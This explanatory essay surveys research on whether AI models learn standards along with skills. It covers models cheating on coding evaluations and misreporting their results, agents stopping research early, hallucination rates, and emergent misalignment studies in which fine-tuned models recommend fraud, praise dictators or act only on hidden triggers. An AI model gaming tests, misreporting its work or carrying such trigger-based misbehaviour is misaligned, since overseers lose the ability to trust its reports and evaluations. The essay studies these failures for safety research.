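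The same combination of skill and poor standards appears in programming. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol scored 88.8 on a test of command-line work, narrowly beating the previous record. METR, an independent evaluator, detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested.

METR did not consider any of its estimates of Sol's skill robust, because the result depended on how it counted the cheating attempts. Each estimate is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model fails half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

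Training that rewards high scores without always checking how the model got them could produce both the skill and the cheating, but neither Epoch AI nor METR tested that explanation.

### Good engineering, rejected research

Besides reporting honestly, a good researcher has to judge which questions are worth pursuing and when the evidence is strong enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two AI papers that were not yet public. For each paper, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing time for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

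The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the researchers who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The other question was how to control the characters a language model adopts. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on an approach after five, and relied on a small set of traits that looked hand-picked.

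The agents could recognise much of what was wrong. A copy of the model that could see only the finished paper reviewed each draft, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't go back to the ideas they had dropped on the first day.

This could be a lack of skill rather than a lack of standards, since many people can recognise a bad novel without being able to write a good one. But both agents stopped with time left and more than half their budget unspent, even though their own reviews rated the papers below the bar for acceptance. The reviewing copy's standard therefore had little influence on when the agents stopped.

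Although the agents judged their work badly, they reported it honestly. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with exciting claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. Epoch AI's models, by contrast, reported their work misleadingly. The difference might come from the models or from the tasks, since Epoch AI asked for a higher number, which a model can get by luck, whereas these agents had to satisfy a reviewer. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat "good research standards" as a single quality that a model has or lacks.

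Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They also disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and the researchers plan to test newer models.

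### Guessing

A simpler standard is to admit ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses on, out of those it fails to answer correctly:

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

The rate varies widely among leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

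Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 questions, and the one with a rate of 4% gives about two. A user would therefore find the first model's answers right 71% of the time and the second's 97% of the time.

Whether a guess is reasonable depends on the cost of being wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and declining is worth nothing, a model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

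$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A model should always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty, as on many exams. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, as might be the case for a question about a drug dose, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. A model that learned from exams without penalties could keep guessing when wrong answers do serious harm, much as the CoinRun network kept running to the right.

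The hallucination rate can't show whether that is what happened. A model might know that it is unsure and guess anyway, which would be a failure to apply a standard, or it might not realise that it is unsure, which would be a failure to recognise that the standard applies. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the more a model knows, the harder the questions it can't answer. But that is unlikely to explain a range from 4% to 59%.

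### Can AI judges work where nobody can check the answer?

Developers want to use AI to judge the quality of research, writing or moral reasoning, because a reliable judge's scores could serve as the reward for training other models. (A network trained to give such scores is called a reward model.) Developers can test a judge of mathematics against known answers, and they might hope that a judge that does well there will also do well on essays, which have no known answers.

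*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested this for creative writing, using 1,800 pairs of texts that were similar in length and equally correct, but in which people preferred one text. Standard reward models, which do well on ordinary tests, agreed with people on only 52.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. Language models acting as judges managed 53.9%. Both had apparently been relying on correctness or length. This failure isn't inevitable, since reward models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict reached as much as 81.8%.

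Results in ethics also call for caution. *MoReBench* (2025) measured how well models reason through moral dilemmas, using lists of points that experts thought a good answer should cover or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics, code and science did not predict how well they did. The test measures reasoning on request, which is close to recognising a standard, and does not show how the same models would act.

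The evidence on research is more mixed. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts considered most damaging, but listed them alongside a lot of minor complaints, and the agents gave the serious flaws no special weight. The reviewers also differed in severity. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports.

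The stricter reviewers were right to reject the papers, but that doesn't prove they can judge research. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have been right as well. A proper test would mix good papers with bad ones.

Researchers can correct for a judge's leniency. *AGC-Bench*, the collection of creativity tests, used three AI judges and estimated how severe each one was from the answers that two of them had both scored. GPT-4.1-mini was much more lenient than Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers adjusted the scores for these differences in severity and trained another model to reproduce the adjusted scores. On three creativity benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, the new judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the adjusted ones.

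That shows that a judge can apply its criteria to new kinds of creative work, but not that the criteria are good, because the scores it had to match came from other AI judges. If all three judges overrated flowery prose, the adjustment would not correct the error and the new judge would learn it. Comparisons with people are more informative. On one collection of creative writing, the new judge matched human ratings about as well as a leading GPT model did, and was less biased in favour of AI-written text. But the same paper cites a large study of marketing ideas in which AI judges agreed poorly with human experts.

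### Is there a general sense of quality?

If one ability lay behind good work in every creative field, there would be more reason to trust a model's taste in a field where nobody has tested it. *AGC-Bench* reports a single creativity factor, which seems to be evidence for such an ability. The factor spans six areas, including stories, humour, figurative language and scientific ideas, and implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between them. It also appears when the researchers use only the tests scored by a formula, so it doesn't depend on the AI judges.

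*CreativityPrism*, an earlier and smaller project, gave nine tasks to 17 models. Its results were less favourable, with scores more closely related within an area than between areas. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because *AGC-Bench* averages many tests within each area before comparing the areas, which removes much of what is peculiar to any one test. Two areas can therefore look closely related even if scores on a single story-writing test poorly predict scores on a single humour test.

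Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but wasn't among the top five in any other area. Like other general factors, the one for creativity may partly reflect model size, which had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the overall creativity score among 42 open models.

People seem to be more specialised than models. On five tasks that both did, the models' creative performance was significantly more uniform, although the best person still beat the best model. A model that writes good metaphors is more likely than a human poet to be good at design problems too, perhaps because its developers trained it for both.

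Models that are better at making something good also seem to be better at recognising it. The researchers asked models to rate 1,862 answers to creativity tasks that people had already rated. Across 74 models, those with higher creativity scores agreed more with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.66). General ability explains part of this, but a correlation of 0.34 remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning and knowledge. This is the best evidence here that skill brings at least the ability to recognise a standard.

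A model's performance can depend heavily on which standard the prompt tells it to apply, even when its abilities stay the same. When the researchers told 18 leading models to "be creative" instead of "be effective", the models' scores rose by 1.40 standard deviations, with almost no loss of valid answers. Turning on extended reasoning in ten other models raised scores by only 0.34. Those 18 models were capable of much more original work than they produced when told to be effective. This isn't a fault, since a user who asks for an effective answer may not want an original one.

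### When a solution stops being a sign of understanding

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* notes that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually give.

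Three days later, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify, connect to earlier ideas and teach. The signatories fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts will replace that process.

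People used to almost always get solutions and insights together, just as the coin in CoinRun's training levels was always at the end of the level, so it hardly mattered which the profession rewarded. It matters a lot now that AI has separated them. A program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether anyone will learn from it, so correctness is much easier to reward in training.

The declaration is mainly about the companies' goals, so it isn't direct evidence about what their models have learned to value. A model might write an unreadable proof because it can't explain the idea, or because nobody asked it to.

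One objection is that the profession has the same fault. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities count papers and citations. Doğan argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), finds the loss of human understanding disturbing but expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, including many that nobody can foresee.

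In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that results aren't enough without understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know and so can't just order answers from a machine. The rejected research papers are a small example of the same difficulty, since the agents could run any experiment but chose the wrong ones.

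Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says mathematicians range from those who value understanding as a means to solving problems to those who value problems as a means to understanding. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. If equally skilled mathematicians can rank the same proof by different criteria, skill at mathematics can't determine which criterion a model learns.

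## Do standards learned in one domain spread to others?

Training teaches a model standards as well as skills, and the model can apply those standards in unrelated domains. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans, recommended fraud or violence to people who wanted money fast, and named Hitler and Stalin as inspiring historical figures. About 20% of its answers to neutral, open-ended questions were like this, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

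Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A control model trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code after the researchers had changed the requests so that users asked for it for educational purposes. Training on insecure code therefore can't be enough to cause the problem. It seems to matter whether users asked for the code to be insecure.

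The misaligned model did worse on tests of deception than a "jailbroken" version, which goes along with malicious requests, but it refused those requests much more often, so it hadn't simply stopped refusing.

The spread was uneven from the start. Most answers were still normal, and models trained on only 500 different examples changed little. Some questions also bring out far more bad behaviour than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), harmlessness scores after narrow fine-tuning could range from 73 to 99 depending on the question (higher is better).

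### The persona account

Training on wrong answers in other domains can cause misalignment, as training on insecure code does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated questions in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, each with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the eight domains made it misaligned, while training on correct answers never did. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank.

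To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and worked as follows:

1. Measure how active each feature is on a set of test questions, before and after training on bad answers.
2. Take the 1,000 features whose activity rose the most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and subtract it from those of the misaligned models.
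4. Keep the features that cause misalignment when added and suppress it when subtracted, then look at the texts that activate them.

This left ten features. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by telling it to play a part. Several others were related to sarcasm.

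Their explanation is that during pretraining, a model has to predict the words of all sorts of characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features for bad characters, because those features make the bad advice more likely. The model then picks up those characters' other habits too.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned, even though a reward is a number and gives the model no malicious text to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", which suggests that the model already had a representation of such a character and that training strengthened it.

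The features that became less active also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the feature whose activity fell most is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. But suppressing many of the features that could repair a misaligned model did little harm in the original model. Losing the helpful assistant's manner is apparently not enough to misalign a model unless something worse replaces it.

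In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. They also concluded that relevant subject matter isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the answers or a model's way of phrasing them plays an important part.

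*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a competing explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But a result from Zhang and colleagues is hard to explain by personas alone. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, and those seem unlikely to evoke a villainous persona. Some of the effect probably comes from moving a model away from its usual manner in any direction.

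### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

The training examples contain only bad code, so a model could have learned to sabotage code and stayed pleasant about everything else. An invented calculation shows why it might not. Suppose the model treats each example as evidence about what kind of character is writing, and compares three kinds. If character $k$ starts with probability $P(k)$ and writes flawed code with probability $p_k$, then after $n$ flawed examples

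$$P(k \mid n) \propto P(k)\,p_k^{\,n}$$

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of flawed code | Share after four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Malicious about everything | 10 | 90% | 90.8% |
| Malicious only about code | 1 | 90% | 9.1% |

Four examples are enough to rule out the helpful character. The other two write flawed code equally often, so more of it can't distinguish them, and the one that was more common in the pretraining text remains more likely. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful character would also supply it, so the code doesn't favour any of the three characters. This matches the educational control. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but the training data is ambiguous in the same way as in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level.

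A narrow change may also require extra parts. In the toy film-review network, suppose the studio trains only on comedies and rewards favourable verdicts. Lowering the cut-off for all films requires changing one number. Keeping the original cut-off for dramas would also require a part that detects comedies, and nothing in the training data rewards the network for building one.

There is some direct evidence for this. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) cites earlier work which found that a generally misaligned solution reaches a lower loss on the narrow task than a narrowly misaligned one. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training on risky financial advice towards a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule, but no schedule produced a model that was clearly better behaved and had learned the bad advice equally well.

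### Is there a shared mechanism?

If emergent misalignment runs through the same parts of a model whatever the training domain, then removing parts found in one domain should help in another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this with individual weights. For each weight $W$ they calculated

$$I = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

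where $L$ is the loss on a set of bad answers. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the bad answers less likely. They chose the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers removed these weights before fine-tuning the model on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved less often outside that domain. This usually worked even when the weights came from one domain and the fine-tuning data from another. Removing random weights didn't have the same effect. Removing the weights that help a model comply with harmful requests didn't either, so emergent misalignment seems to be a different problem from ordinary harmful compliance.

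The experiments on harmful compliance are still relevant because they separate producing harm from recognising it. Orgad and colleagues removed at most about one weight in 100,000 from each model, then tried to force harmful answers by writing the first few words themselves. Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, but the model could still identify nearly every harmful request. They describe its understanding of harm as largely intact, which is a little generous, since it also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

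In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head pushed the model's activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001.

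They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Bad advice about | Misaligned answers, all heads as trained | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Moving their outputs from one copy to another restored between 59% and 119% of their usual effect on which answers the model preferred. But the test used only nine prompts. All the sample answers used for the rankings also came from the medical copy, which might have made the three copies look more alike than they are.

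A more important limit is that both experiments used the same three sets of bad advice, all in one format, with a user asking for a recommendation and an assistant giving one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. In the new formats, the same content caused about half as much misalignment on average.

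They also compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical copy's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same copy raised them to 15.3%. These results are inconsistent with a single "evil direction" for all kinds of training.

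Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which fades with distance from the training data. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. But the models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning (−0.07), so fine-tuning created it.

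They take this as evidence against a general evil persona, since models told to act evil showed no trend with distance on average. But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the trend seems to differ between models rather than be absent.

I don't think these findings force a choice between a persona and ordinary generalisation.

 

A single feature for bad characters could respond most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. Bad behaviour would then fade as prompts became less similar to that data, even though the same feature caused it throughout. There is good evidence that different kinds of bad advice share a feature, but it is doubtful that advice and code do.

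A model's behavior after fine-tuning also depends partly on what it was like before. Zhang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its pretrained version, question by question, and found that the harmlessness of their answers was weakly correlated (about 0.3). Activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores afterwards.

### Misaligned, or just worse?

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) raises several objections to the usual measure of emergent misalignment, which is the share of answers to a few open questions that an AI judge rates as misaligned. A model that has lost some medical knowledge can give dangerous advice even if its standards haven't changed. The share also depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold, and it can't show which behaviours have changed.

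Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and made-up facts. It leaves out items from the training domain and tests the model's abilities separately. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, because it uses up half of the remaining room. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. These are the averages for five of the models:

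| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Some of Ministral's large shift may be lost ability. That can't explain Gemma-4-31B, which lost none and still became more deceptive. (Deception was common before fine-tuning, so the formula makes the change look large. From a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of 17 points.)

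Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but this may not mean that newer models resist emergent misalignment. The model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

In the benchmark, training on insecure code, as in the original experiment, produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had made standard, averaged over the eight models, although it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Scores on the standard questions track the overall size of the change fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but are much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

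### Can good standards spread?

A little training on good examples from another domain can mostly stop a bad standard from spreading, without fully removing it where it began. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Only 0.5% of its answers were then misaligned. Even after further training, though, it was more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

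Even the speed of the repair may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a model at once, but traced most of this to a difference in answer length. With the lengths evened out, models went back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed.

Repair also only returns a model to standards it had before. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an attempt to improve on them, which Gurnee and colleagues call counterfactual reflection training. They reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as follows:

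1. Start the model on ten thousand tasks and stop each one partway through.
2. Add a question that asks the model to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
3. Have the model write a reflection with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in front of it, applying the relevant ones to the task.
4. Delete the principles, and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and question alone.

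The training never rewarded good conduct in the tasks, and the tests never asked for a reflection. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another, the model played a professional with secret instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

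After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the J-space more often during the tests. To find out whether they mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words from both versions of the model:

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, words removed | Trained | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
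| Secret instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the planted bug, the removal reversed about five sixths of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, so it can't simply have damaged the model's ability to write an honest report. On the secret instructions, it reversed only about half of the improvement.

The test with secret instructions is the better evidence that a standard spread. Some of the training tasks involved cheating at software, such as disabling a function to silence a failing test, which is similar to planting a bug. Role-play as a medical consultant or legal assistant is less similar to those tasks. The improvement there was larger, but the explanation for it was less complete.

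Other researchers have tested whether safety training on some kinds of harm carries over to others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained to be helpful but not safe and fine-tuned it on examples that followed a written constitution. Safety improved significantly even in categories of harm that the researchers left out of the examples. The ethical approach that did best on familiar problems was not always the best on unfamiliar ones. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) adds an ethical term to the training objective and reports less emergent misalignment and some spread of good behaviour.

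These results are promising, but extending caution from one kind of harmful request to another is a smaller step than going from writing insecure code to praising dictators. The spread of good behaviour is also harder to detect, because a model that already gives no misaligned answers to the test questions cannot do better on them.

### One disposition, many skills

A standard can affect every domain even if each domain has its own neurons. Suppose a model has separate parts for medicine and finance, and each part gives a possible answer $a$ a score $u_d(a)$ for how much it would help the user. One shared setting $s$ then determines how the model uses these scores:

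$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_a \; s \cdot u_d(a)$$

Suppose the medical part gives "see a doctor" a score of 2 and "ignore it" a score of −3, while the financial part gives "spread your savings" 1 and "bet it all" −4. The model picks the good answer in both domains when $s = 1$, but picks "ignore it" and "bet it all" when $s = -1$. Its knowledge of medicine and finance is unchanged, and it needs that knowledge to pick the worst answer.

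Experiments designed to find specialised neurons could easily miss such a setting. If two domains each used 1,000 neurons of their own and shared ten more that controlled $s$, their lists of neurons would overlap by 10/2,010, or 0.5%, well below the 3.0% that Han and colleagues found between domains. Attribution patching might not list the ten shared neurons, because they would probably have the same activation on both problems in a pair. Real models are more complicated, but a persona feature could act as $s$, since it is a direction in the residual stream that all later layers can use.

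Someone testing a model domain by domain therefore needs to treat skills and standards differently. A low score in medicine is weak evidence of how well the model knows law. But if the model gives deliberately bad medical advice, that is a reason to check every other subject, including those where it has always done well.

A clean result is less informative, because $s$ can depend on the prompt. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger, and the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. This can also happen by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three common remedies, including mixing good data with the bad and training on good examples afterwards. After each remedy, a model could pass the standard tests but still behave badly in contexts that resembled its bad training.

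Contexts that trigger misbehavior are easy to miss. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, and the model misbehaves on 20% of those prompts, a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has an 82% chance of seeing no misbehavior. Covering more subjects helps only if one of them contains the trigger, so it makes sense to vary the format and situation too.

Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning than testing its behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. They knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the bad behaviour. The toxic persona still ranked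 in the top 100 when they ranked features using only the training data. However, they haven't shown that anyone could identify it as dangerous without a test that provokes the behaviour.
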